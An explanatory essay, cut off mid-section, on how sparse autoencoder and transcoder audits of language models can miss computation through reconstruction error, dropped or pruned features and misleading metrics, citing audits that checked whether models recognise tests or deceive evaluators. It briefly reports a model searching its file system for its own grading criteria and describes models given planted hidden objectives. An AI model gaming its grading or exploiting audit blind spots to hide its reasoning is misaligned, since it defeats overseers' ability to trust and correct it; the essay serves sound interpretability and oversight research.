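# Can discarded features and reconstruction error hide the computation overseers most need to see?

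## How a sparse autoencoder audit works and what it discards

An interpretability audit examines a language model's internal activity, rather than the text it writes, to find out how it produces its outputs. Developers run these audits as part of safety testing because a model's answers may not reveal, for example, whether it recognises that it is being tested. One common approach breaks the internal activity into many parts called features, attaches a short description to each, and looks at which ones are present. The features do not capture all of the activity, and auditors do not read every feature. A safety conclusion based on the features they read could therefore miss something in the unread features or in the activity that no feature captures.

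Anthropic, an AI company, faced this problem when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Its researchers compared a snapshot from partway through the later stage of training with the final model, and made a ranked list of the features whose strength had changed most. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model's safety document, reports that features for fake or fictional content had grown stronger on tests that tempt the model to misbehave. No feature related to deception or secrecy appeared on the list. The company cited that absence in discussing whether the model was trying to fool its evaluators, but called the experiments "far from airtight" and said they could not rule out the possibility. The absence is weaker evidence the more ways a deceptive computation could have been present without appearing on the list.

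Anthropic also tried features of this kind, among other tools, in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a later internal audit that relied on a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a passage of text. That text also leaves things out, so the same question applies to this tool.

### Activations and superposition

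A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and processes each token through a stack of layers. At any one layer the token has an activation, a vector of often a few thousand numbers that holds what the model has computed at that position so far. In each layer, attention updates the activation with information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the result at each position separately. Both components add their updates to the residual stream, a running total that later layers read.

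Reading an activation one neuron (a single unit of an MLP) at a time works poorly because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so must "smear" them across many neurons, as *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) puts it. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) calls superposition a hypothesised mechanism, which seems the right level of confidence. If the hypothesis is right, each concept has its own direction in the space of activations. There can be more directions than dimensions because directions need not be perpendicular, and the overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present on any one token.

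A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. A feature is a direction it learns, together with that direction's strength on each input. A concept is something the model being audited represents or computes. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly distinguish the numerical feature from the concept a person describes in words. Auditors need this distinction because the model can contain a concept that no feature matches.

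### Rebuilding an activation from features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train on activations collected from the model. It computes

f = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

where x is the activation. The encoder matrix E produces one score for each feature, and the function σ sets most of the scores to zero, which leaves the list of feature strengths f. Each column of the decoder matrix D is one feature's direction. The decoder adds these directions together in proportion to their strengths, and the result x̂ is the reconstruction. The vectors b and c are constant offsets.

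The full set of features, called the dictionary, has many more entries than the activation. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs with between 16,000 and one million features for Google's Gemma 3 models. Only 10 to 150 of those features should be active on a typical token. For σ, these SAEs use JumpReLU, which leaves a score unchanged if it exceeds that feature's own learned threshold and otherwise returns zero. A common alternative, TopK, keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero.

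What the features fail to reproduce is the reconstruction error, ε. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as the activation minus the SAE's output, so that by definition

x = x̂ + ε.

Training adjusts the SAE to minimise a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared length of the error. The second is the number of active features multiplied by λ. Older SAEs penalise the sum of the feature strengths instead of the count. Without the second term, a wide dictionary could copy activations closely through dense mixtures of features that nobody could read. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the first term prevents the encoder from producing sparse labels that do not preserve the activation. Raising λ makes the descriptions shorter but the errors larger, and even a low total loss does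 not guarantee that the features mean anything to a person.

In a toy example, an activation has three numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The encoder scores each feature by multiplying its direction by the activation, entry by entry, and adding the results. The offsets are zero, and the thresholds are 4.5 for A and B and 2 for C. On a token with activation x = (3, 4, 1), A scores 3, B scores 4, and C scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Only C passes its threshold, so the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0) and the error is (0, 0, 1).

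The squared length of x is 26 and that of the error is 1, so by this measure a single feature has recovered 96% of the activation, but none of the third number. If the model used the third number to mark conversations that look like tests, no feature in this dictionary could show it.

With λ = 4, the training objective favors leaving the gap. The loss on this token is 1 + 4 = 5. A fourth feature pointing along (0, 0, 1) would bring the error to zero, but two features would then be active and the loss would rise to 8. The same penalty can also favor keeping a feature inactive when the dictionary does contain it. On a token with x = (0.9, 1.2, 0), C scores 1.5 and stays below its threshold. The whole activation becomes error, giving a loss of 2.25, which is lower than the loss of 4 if C fired.

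### From features to graphs of computation

An SAE describes the model's activations at one point in the network. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it describes a step of computation. The transcoder's reconstruction error is the true output minus the predicted output.

Ameisen and colleagues used a version in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They used it to draw attribution graphs, each covering a single prompt. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the candidate next tokens, and the edges show how strongly one node influences another. Because the features do not reproduce the MLP outputs exactly, the researchers add the reconstruction error as separate nodes so that the graph's totals still match the original model. These error nodes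 have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and they have no description.

### Where an audit loses computation

Before training an SAE, auditors choose which part of the network to cover, and this choice already excludes some information. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic trained one SAE on a middle layer. An SAE there can capture only what the residual stream carries at that depth, so it misses whatever the model computes later. McDougall and colleagues cover far more of the network, training SAEs at three sites in every layer, as well as transcoders.

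Even that leaves out the attention patterns, the weights that determine which earlier tokens a position draws on. Ameisen and colleagues hold these patterns fixed when they build a graph, and they give an example where this removes the interesting part of the computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier Anthropic model, answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces its answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct option.

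Within the chosen layer, the dictionary will lack some concepts. *Circuit Tracing* attributes part of what its transcoders miss to dictionaries too small to hold a feature for every concept the model might know. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) created such gaps on purpose. It gave two language models hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, and audited them with reference dictionaries built without those objectives. The planted concepts appeared in the reconstruction error. An SAE trained only on that error produced features whose strongest examples named the dessert, and suppressing the features found this way eliminated the planted behaviours. Because the gaps were deliberate, the experiment shows that reconstruction error can contain something that drives behaviour, but not how often it does.

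Applying one dictionary to several versions of a model can leave a related gap. For Sonnet 4.5, auditors checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable across snapshots. That check would expose a general breakdown, but it could easily miss one narrow concept that later training had added, since a single weak direction barely changes an average.

Other concepts have a feature that sometimes fails to fire when it should. One cause is the threshold in the toy case. Another is feature absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a more general one. For example, a feature for American cities might respond to all of them except New York and Los Angeles. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. An auditor who watches one promising feature may therefore miss part of the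 concept.

The next step is to describe what each feature means. There are too many features to label by hand, so a language model does most of the labelling. It compares texts on which a feature is strong with texts on which it is weak, and proposes a description. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains a common way to score these descriptions. The labelling model uses its description to predict which held-out texts activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

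A label can still be wrong in ways that ordinary examples don't reveal. Ameisen and colleagues could check every case of two-digit addition, and they found that a feature they had thought was about sums ending in 5 was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expected worse problems in less orderly domains, such as the many gradations of refusal.

Features that resist labelling tend to drop out of the analysis, along with two other groups:

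- Dead features almost never fire. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts a feature as dead if none of the last 10 million training activations selected it. With an extra training term that revives such features, at most 3 of the 16,384 in any of its SAEs were dead at the recorded checkpoints. Dropping them costs little, since they add nothing to the reconstruction of ordinary text.
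- Dense features fire on so many tokens that no single concept fits them. McDougall and colleagues add a training penalty against high-frequency features, so some of this thinning happens before an auditor opens the dictionary.

Unreadable features are the more worrying group, because they may contribute to the model's computation. To explain how a model completes a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, Ameisen and colleagues kept a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. A strict readability rule would have excluded it.

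Attribution graphs lose more through pruning. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers score every node by its influence on the output, summed over all paths, and keep only the most influential. Their default settings cut the number of nodes roughly tenfold. The score measures influence on the model's output at only one position, so a node that prepares something for later in the response can rank low.

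The default graphs also show only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress a group of "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents facts about somebody, an auditor needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

Some graphs contain few features even before pruning. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Nearly every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, and they could not trace where the refusal came from. They point out that the prompt was unlike the transcoder's usual inputs, but safety auditors care about disguised requests like this one.

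People review only part of what remains after these steps. The published Sonnet 4.5 tables list the ten features that rose most on each set of prompts. For Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026, Anthropic worked at a larger scale and started from concepts specified in advance, including deception and reward hacking (gaming the training signal). An automated pipeline found matching features, and the team added others noticed in earlier investigations. The pipeline sampled transcripts from training and flagged those where a feature's peak strength fell in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts, the pipeline removed groups that looked uninteresting, and staff read the most concerning of the rest.

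One of the procedure's findings, flagged by a "strategic manipulation" feature, was an episode in which the model searched the file system for its own grading criteria. But readers would probably never have seen a feature that was outside the concept list, or one that was moderately active across many transcripts without ever peaking.

### Dropped features and reconstruction error

The losses inside a covered layer fall into two terms of one equation. Write fᵢ for the strength of feature i and dᵢ for its direction. Then

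x = c + Σ(read) fᵢdᵢ + Σ(dropped) fᵢdᵢ + ε

where the first sum runs over the features an auditor has interpreted and the second over all the others. The discarded part of the activation is the second sum plus ε. The points of loss differ in where they send the missing activity, and in what an auditor can still get back.

| Point of loss | Where the activity goes | What remains available |
|---|---|---|
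| No dictionary for that layer or component | Outside the equation | The raw activity, with no features to read it by |
| Concept the dictionary never learned | Mostly ε, partly other features | The error vector on every token |
| Feature that fails to fire | ε or a neighbouring feature | The encoder's score before the threshold |
| Feature dropped as dead, dense or unreadable | Dropped sum | Its strength, direction and example texts |
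| Node pruned from a graph | Dropped sum, or ε for an error node | Its influence score in the full graph |
| Feature nobody looked at | Dropped sum | Everything known about a read feature, often including an automatic label |

A dropped feature has a measured strength on every token, although it has no accepted meaning. Even without a label for it, an auditor can return to it later, count how often it fires on suspicious transcripts, or ablate it (set it to zero or an average value) and see how the output changes.

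The reconstruction error ε can also be measured exactly, but it is a single vector per token, with no separate parts to label or rank. Engels and colleagues argue that it is a mixture of some error that looks like features a larger dictionary would learn and some that may not have the form of sparse features at all. Peng and colleagues note that a reconstruction x̂ holds strictly less information than the activation it came from. A finding that no deception feature was active applies to x̂ and is not direct evidence about ε. Reading more features shrinks the dropped sum but does not change ε. Training a larger dictionary may shrink ε, but someone then has more features to read.

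## Measuring how much is left out and whether the model uses it

The part of the computation that an audit discards may or may not matter to the model's output, and its size alone doesn't show which. A large reconstruction error may lie in directions that later layers ignore, while a small one may contain the signal that determines the answer. Researchers therefore measure both the size of the discarded part and how the output changes when they remove it. These measurements often disagree, so an audit that reports only the most favorable one can look far more thorough than it was.

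### The size of the error

The usual measure of size is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation, and E is the average over all tokens in a test set. An SAE that returned the average activation for every token would score 1, and a perfect one would score 0. Many papers instead report 1 − FVU, called "variance explained". On a similar normalised measure, Ameisen and colleagues report an error of 11.5% for a 10-million-feature transcoder, their largest on an 18-layer research model, and 21.7% for a 30-million-feature transcoder, their largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

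Like the stability check on Sonnet 4.5's snapshots, this average can miss a single narrow concept. It also gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, which may not be the ones an auditor cares about.

The weighting can distort the score badly, as Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, demonstrate. Many language models produce massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few entries of the vector on particular tokens. These values can be nearly the same whatever the input, yet they are so large that most of the variance in a middle layer lies along a single direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

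FVU = w × FVU(main direction) + (1 − w) × FVU(everything else)

An SAE reproduces the main direction almost perfectly, so the first term nearly disappears and the reported score is about (1 − w) times the error on everything else. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.11% of the variance lies outside the main direction. Delisle and Tan's SAE failed to explain 33% of that remainder, but this is less than 0.04% of the total variance, so it still explains 99.96% of the total.

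Qwen is the extreme case, and the dictionaries in this experiment were small, with only four times as many features as the activation has entries. The distortion is milder in Gemma Scope 2, where the error outside the main direction is about 2.1 times the overall figure, so a dictionary with an FVU of 10% would miss about 21% of the variance outside that direction. An auditor can easily correct for this by removing the main direction from both x and x̂ before computing the score. Skipping the first token of each text, where massive activations often occur, is not a reliable substitute. It cut the main direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen.

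### The effect on predictions

A substitution test replaces x with x̂ at one layer while the model is running, and lets the later layers carry on from there. This deletes ε at that layer and nothing else. Researchers often express the damage as loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_normal)

L is the model's loss, which is the average negative log probability it gives to the actual next token. The three versions are the loss when the activation is ablated, when the SAE's reconstruction replaces it, and when the model is unchanged.

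Suppose the loss is 10 with the layer ablated, 2.4 with the SAE's reconstruction in its place, and 2.0 in the original model. The SAE has then recovered 95% of the loss, but ablating a whole layer damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. The rise from 2.0 to 2.4 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token has fallen by a third.

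Loss recovered also ignores every token except the correct one. If the model's second choice switches from the start of a refusal to the start of a compliant answer, while the probability of the correct token stays the same, the score does not change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is more sensitive because it compares the full lists of next-token probabilities, P from the normal model and Q after the substitution:

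KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, so it includes some trivial changes, such as a shift in probability between two interchangeable synonyms. Averaging over ordinary text also dilutes the divergence, as it does FVU. If the substitution ruins the prediction on one token in ten thousand, with a divergence of 2 on that token, the average rises by only 0.0002. For a safety audit, the per-token divergence on the transcripts under investigation is more useful than this average.

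A large reconstruction error can also have little effect on the model's output. Some researchers train "end-to-end" SAEs to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reports that these SAEs generally have a large reconstruction error and a low KL divergence. But the SAEs may produce the right output through different computations in the later layers, in which case a low divergence is poor evidence that the features describe what the model was doing.

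### Coverage scores for attribution graphs

Attribution graphs need their own measures, which should capture how much of the influence on an output passes through error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. The rescaled edges can be treated as probabilities for a walk that starts at the predicted token and steps backwards through the graph. Every walk ends at a prompt token or an error node, because only those have no incoming edges.

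The replacement score is the probability that the walk passes only through features and ends at a prompt token. The completeness score gives partial credit. It is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

Ameisen and colleagues give scores for a representative prompt from a patent text, which the model completes with "telephone". The graph from their 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph from single-layer transcoders with the same total number of features has scores of 0.78 and 0.37. So even in the better graph, 39% of the influence on the answer traces back to a node with no description.

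Cross-layer and single-layer transcoders differ little in completeness but a great deal in replacement, probably mostly because their paths differ in length. If a fifth of the input at every step comes from error nodes, a two-step path avoids them with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a four-step path with probability 0.41. On another example prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the single-layer ones.

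But a shorter path can be less accurate. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer graph contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapses into features at the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works through such a chain, the shorter graph misdescribes the computation. A higher replacement score can therefore come with a less accurate account of the mechanism.

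Pruning lowers the scores further. To measure by how much, Ameisen and colleagues count every pruned node as an error node and recompute completeness. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, they found:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The threshold is roughly the share of total influence on the output that the remaining nodes must account for. Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 makes it far easier to read but raises the share of input from unseen sources from 13% to 42%. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds arbitrary, a compromise between keeping important paths and producing a graph that a person can understand.

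Later work uses much the same pruning settings but often discards some features before pruning starts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) keeps the 4,096 most influential features, then prunes to the smallest graph that retains 80% of the node influence and 95% of the edge influence. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) starts from the top 7,500 features, on the grounds that the others are unlikely to matter. Anyone judging such a graph needs to know whether the completeness score was computed before or after these cuts.

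Even a correctly computed score has three limits. Both scores use absolute values, so two strong inputs that cancel each other count as a lot of influence even though their combined effect is zero. The total also includes only what the graph can represent, which leaves out how attention patterns form. Finally, the scores treat all missing influence alike. An error node that supplies 3% of the input to a refusal feature barely lowers completeness, even if that 3% pushes the feature over its threshold.

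Developers usually train a transcoder to reduce reconstruction error, not to score well on these measures, and hope that the replacement score improves as a result. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for cross-layer transcoders, reports that optimising the replacement score directly gave unstable, noisy results.

### Why an exact match proves no coverage

Reports of attribution graphs often mention that the graph's version of the model reproduces the original output exactly. This is true by construction, because the error node is defined as e = y − ŷ, where y is an MLP's true output and ŷ is the transcoder's prediction. Adding e to ŷ gives y however inaccurate the prediction is.

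A transcoder with no features would pass the same test. Its prediction would be zero, so every error node would equal the entire MLP output, and the result would still match exactly even though the transcoder explained none of the computation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that the match also holds only for the prompt being studied, because the error terms are specific to that input.

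Measuring coverage requires leaving out the error nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder and added no corrections, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They used only prompts that the original model gets right with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens do not inflate the figure. The test is demanding because each layer's error feeds into the next, so an error at one layer can ruin the output.

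Another approach keeps the error nodes fixed, changes something else, and compares how the graph's version of the model and the original react. One layer after the change, the effects in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, and the graph's version was less accurate about the size of effects than about their direction. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstruct activations better.

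Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the effect of the ablation in the original model. This is decent evidence for the connections in the graph, but it doesn't test whether the graph omits others. They also held attention patterns fixed throughout.

### Comparing the error with random noise

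Any change to an activation disturbs the model's predictions somewhat, so a substitution test needs a baseline. In 2024, Wes Gurnee ran a test with one on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. He replaced the residual stream at one layer at a time with its SAE reconstruction, and then, separately, with a random point at the same distance from the true activation. Across two million tokens, the reconstruction disturbed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer.

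The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, so it could not come only from errors accumulating across a text. The SAEs seemed to lose something that the model specifically relied on. The ratio was much lower, between 0.9 and 1.7, for SAEs on the output of attention layers, perhaps because replacing one component's output disrupts the model less than replacing the running total of everything computed so far.

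Lee and Heimersheim reran the comparison and traced much of the gap to the choice of noise. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Random noise is spread evenly over all directions, so most of it falls in directions the model barely uses. For a fairer baseline, they generated two random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and moved the original activation in the direction of the difference between them. Using the difference between two real activations gave similar results.

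The SAE error no longer stood out against this noise. At layer 6, SAEs at every sparsity level Lee and Heimersheim tried did about as much damage as the new baseline. Results at other layers varied considerably, and they say the variation remains unexplained. They also found a flaw in an earlier baseline that Heimersheim had helped design. That baseline moved the activation towards another one, which partly subtracted the original and made the noise look more harmful than it should have.

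Lee and Heimersheim's correction removes the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but it is only partly reassuring for an auditor, because their results still count against the idea that the error is noise the model ignores. If concepts correspond to directions, the difference between two real activations is a mixture of real features. The SAE error then does about as much damage as shifting a few of the model's concepts, chosen at random, by the same distance.

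### What a larger dictionary would and would not recover

If the error matters, the natural remedy is a bigger dictionary. To test how much this could help, Engels and colleagues measured how much of the error ε is a fixed linear function of the activation x. They fitted a matrix B to bring Bx as close as possible to ε, and called Bx the linear error and the remainder, ε − Bx, the nonlinear error.

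The toy dictionary from the previous section shows why this is informative. On the first token, the error was the third number of x, because no feature pointed in that direction. A matrix that copies the third number and sets the others to zero would predict that error perfectly. It fails on the second token, where feature C existed but stayed below its threshold. Directions missing from the dictionary tend to produce linear error, while thresholds and other interactions tend to produce nonlinear error.

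Engels and colleagues applied the method to about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. They could predict more of the variance in the error's length, 70% to 95% in most cases. They checked that the map was not just undoing shrinkage, the tendency of reconstructions to be shorter than the original activations.

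As dictionaries grew wider at a fixed sparsity, the linear error fell, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same in the middle layers of the two Gemma models. Engels and colleagues infer that most of the features a larger SAE would learn are in the linear part of the error. A more thorough search for the best combination of SAE features on each token cut the total error by 3% to 5% but barely reduced the nonlinear part.

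Larger SAEs also failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a large SAE's squared error on that token well. So if a suspicious transcript has unusually high error, training a larger SAE would probably reduce the error but still leave the transcript among the worst explained.

The two kinds of error differ less than their names suggest. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each kind, the one for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for linear error, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. Their substitution test matters more for an audit. They added one kind of error at a time back to the reconstruction, and each restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, including the nonlinear error, which scaling may never remove.

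### Removing and restoring error in a circuit

Average damage on ordinary text does not show whether the error takes part in a particular behaviour. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested this for grammar. They looked for the features and error nodes that two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, use to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They then kept a chosen circuit C, ablated everything else by setting it to its average value, and computed

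faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the model's preference for the correct verb form, M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model.

About 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the performance, as long as the circuit could include error nodes. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model, and that adding more features did not restore full performance. Removing the error nodes of MLPs and attention layers did less harm. Some of this difference is expected because the residual stream carries the results of all earlier layers, so its error can include anything lost from any of them.

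They also ran the test in reverse, leaving all the error nodes in place and ablating a few features from the circuit. This was enough to eliminate the model's ability to do the task. The error was necessary for good performance, in other words, but could not produce it alone. (Marks and colleagues call this reverse test "completeness", with an ideal score of 0. It has nothing to do with the completeness score of attribution graphs, where the ideal is 1.)

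Other researchers later investigated where the error's influence goes. They gave Gemma-2-2B sentence openings such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". When they set the residual-stream error at the last token to its average in every layer except the final two, faithfulness fell to 0.13. With the error still ablated, they then restored about 25 features around layers 18 and 19 to their values in the unablated model, and faithfulness rose to roughly 0.75 to 0.85, depending on the details of the ablation.

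Most of the error's effect on this task evidently passes through features that a later SAE captures. That is encouraging for an audit, since computation that is unreadable at one layer may become readable at a later one. But the restored features include ones for plural subjects, which come close to encoding the answer. Restoring them shows where the information arrives, but not what form it had in the error.

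The same project found a weakness in the faithfulness measure. When the model has no clear preference for either verb form, the denominator is close to zero and the score can take absurd values. When the researchers restricted the test to the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model was confident, the average faithfulness of one circuit of about 1,000 nodes dropped from 0.83 to 0.53. The new average also hid the fact that the circuit worked on about half the prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

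### What the error might contain

These experiments fit more than one explanation of the error. The simplest is that the error contains ordinary features that the dictionary has not learned. The planted objectives described in the previous section show that this can happen, and the linear part of the error in Engels and colleagues' measurements also suggests this. The explanation is a little less plausible for the grammar circuit, where error nodes mattered across many consecutive layers, each with its own SAE. Singular and plural subjects are so common in English that it would be odd for one dictionary after another to miss them.

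The error may instead hold intermediate steps. A model can build up a feature over several layers, and the unfinished versions may not correspond to any property of the text that an SAE would pick out. They would show up as error in each layer until the feature was complete. The recovery around layers 18 and 19 fits this explanation, but unlearned features that feed into the same later features would produce the same recovery, so the experiment cannot distinguish the two. The difference matters to an auditor because an intermediate step eventually becomes a readable feature, whereas an unlearned feature might influence the output without ever becoming readable.

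The damage could also be an artefact. Activations stripped of their error never occur in normal operation, so they might disrupt the model simply because they are unfamiliar, even if the error carried nothing useful. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gives this some support. Real activations sit on plateaus, where a small change hardly affects the later layers. Activations assembled from SAE features had no such plateaus around them, which suggests that the model processes them differently.

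Artefacts cannot be the whole explanation in the grammar circuits. To decide which nodes to include, Marks and colleagues estimated the effect of giving a node the value it has on a matching sentence, rather than deleting it. For example, an error node from "The teacher" would take its value from "The teachers". Both values are real errors from almost identical inputs, so the swap should have almost no effect on the choice of verb if the errors carry no information about singular and plural. Some error nodes had a large enough estimated effect to enter the circuit.

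The most likely answer is a mixture of all three, in proportions nobody has measured. An audit should therefore treat reconstruction error as unknown computation that the model uses. To call it noise, auditors would need evidence from the behaviour they are investigating, such as a test showing that swapping the error between honest and deceptive transcripts doesn't change the output.

### Problems with the measures themselves

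*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether good scores show that a dictionary has found the right features. The researchers built artificial activations from known features. Each activation was a vector of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 features from a fixed list of 3,200. The researchers then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, using the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

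When some features were much rarer than others, as in real language models, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most frequent, and they missed nearly all the rare ones. The result comes from synthetic data and may exaggerate the failure in real models. Still, it shows that a method can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features, and the features that a safety audit looks for are likely to be rare in ordinary text.

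Korznikov and colleagues also compared normal SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with deliberately handicapped ones, in which they fixed the feature directions or the encoder at random values, or let the directions move only slightly from a random start. The handicapped SAEs scored nearly as well:

| Test | Handicapped SAEs | Normal SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
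| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Auditors can't use any of these scores to certify a dictionary. An auditor who wants to cite a score should train a handicapped SAE on the same activations and report the difference between the two SAEs' scores. These results don't show that normal SAE features are random. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that training can reduce the loss a great deal by slightly adjusting the starting directions, without finding the model's own features.

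Reproducibility is a further check, because two SAEs that had both found the model's real features should agree with each other. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited training, reconstruction loss could appear to have settled while the similarity between feature directions from separate runs was still within 1.5% of that expected between random dictionaries. Longer training improved the agreement between directions, but agreement about when features fire lagged behind.

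Delisle and Tan found a related problem in rankings by ablation, which auditors use to decide which features deserve attention. In five models with strong massive activations, the top-ranked features were less reproducible than features picked at random. They ranked features by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero. On average, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with between 19 and 27 of 50 random features.

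The cause is again the main direction. An SAE can rebuild it from several features that each point partly along it and partly elsewhere, so that the stray parts cancel out. Removing one feature breaks the cancellation and does a lot of damage, even though the feature may not represent anything. When Delisle and Tan removed the main direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose to between 73% and 99.5%. A large ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a meaningful role, unless the auditor has dealt with this direction first.

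### Older results and newer dictionaries

The dispute over random noise is based on GPT-2 small and on SAEs from 2024 or earlier, so its ratios are a poor guide to current models. Ameisen and colleagues' coverage scores of 0.80 and 0.61 come from a research model with 18 layers. They reported almost twice as much reconstruction error on Claude 3.5 Haiku, even with three times as many features, so the coverage scores would need to be measured again for a larger model.

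Engels and colleagues used JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries, the same broad designs that developers use now, and their results held across three models. But their claim that nonlinear error stays constant as dictionary width increases applies only to middle layers. They found a slight decline in other layers. Marks and colleagues saw the same disruption with an older style of SAE on Pythia and with JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma, so a single outdated training method is unlikely to be the cause.

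Newer dictionaries have reduced some faults, but reconstruction error remains. Massive activations cause much less distortion in Gemma Scope 2 than in Delisle and Tan's own SAEs for Qwen. Their method of setting the main direction aside cut the remaining error by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested.

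## When missing parts bias the picture

An auditor can measure how large the discarded part is and how much the model relies on it, but those measurements don't show whether it resembles the rest. If an audit drops a tenth of the features and they are much like the others, the remaining features still give a fair picture of the model. The picture is wrong if the dropped tenth contains most of the features that matter for safety, and reading the remaining features more carefully won't correct it. Statisticians face the same problem when people don't answer survey questions, and much of their theory carries over to audits.

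### Three kinds of missing data

The theory goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which asks when an analyst may ignore the process that makes data go missing. Statisticians now distinguish three cases, and earnings are a good example because many people decline to report them. In the annual supplement to the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, 43% of workers had missing earnings by 2015, as Bollinger, Hirsch and colleagues (2019) report in *Trouble in the Tails?*

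Earnings are missing completely at random if the chance that somebody fails to report them does not depend on what they earn. For example, if a computer fault deletes a random batch of forms, the remaining sample is smaller but still representative.

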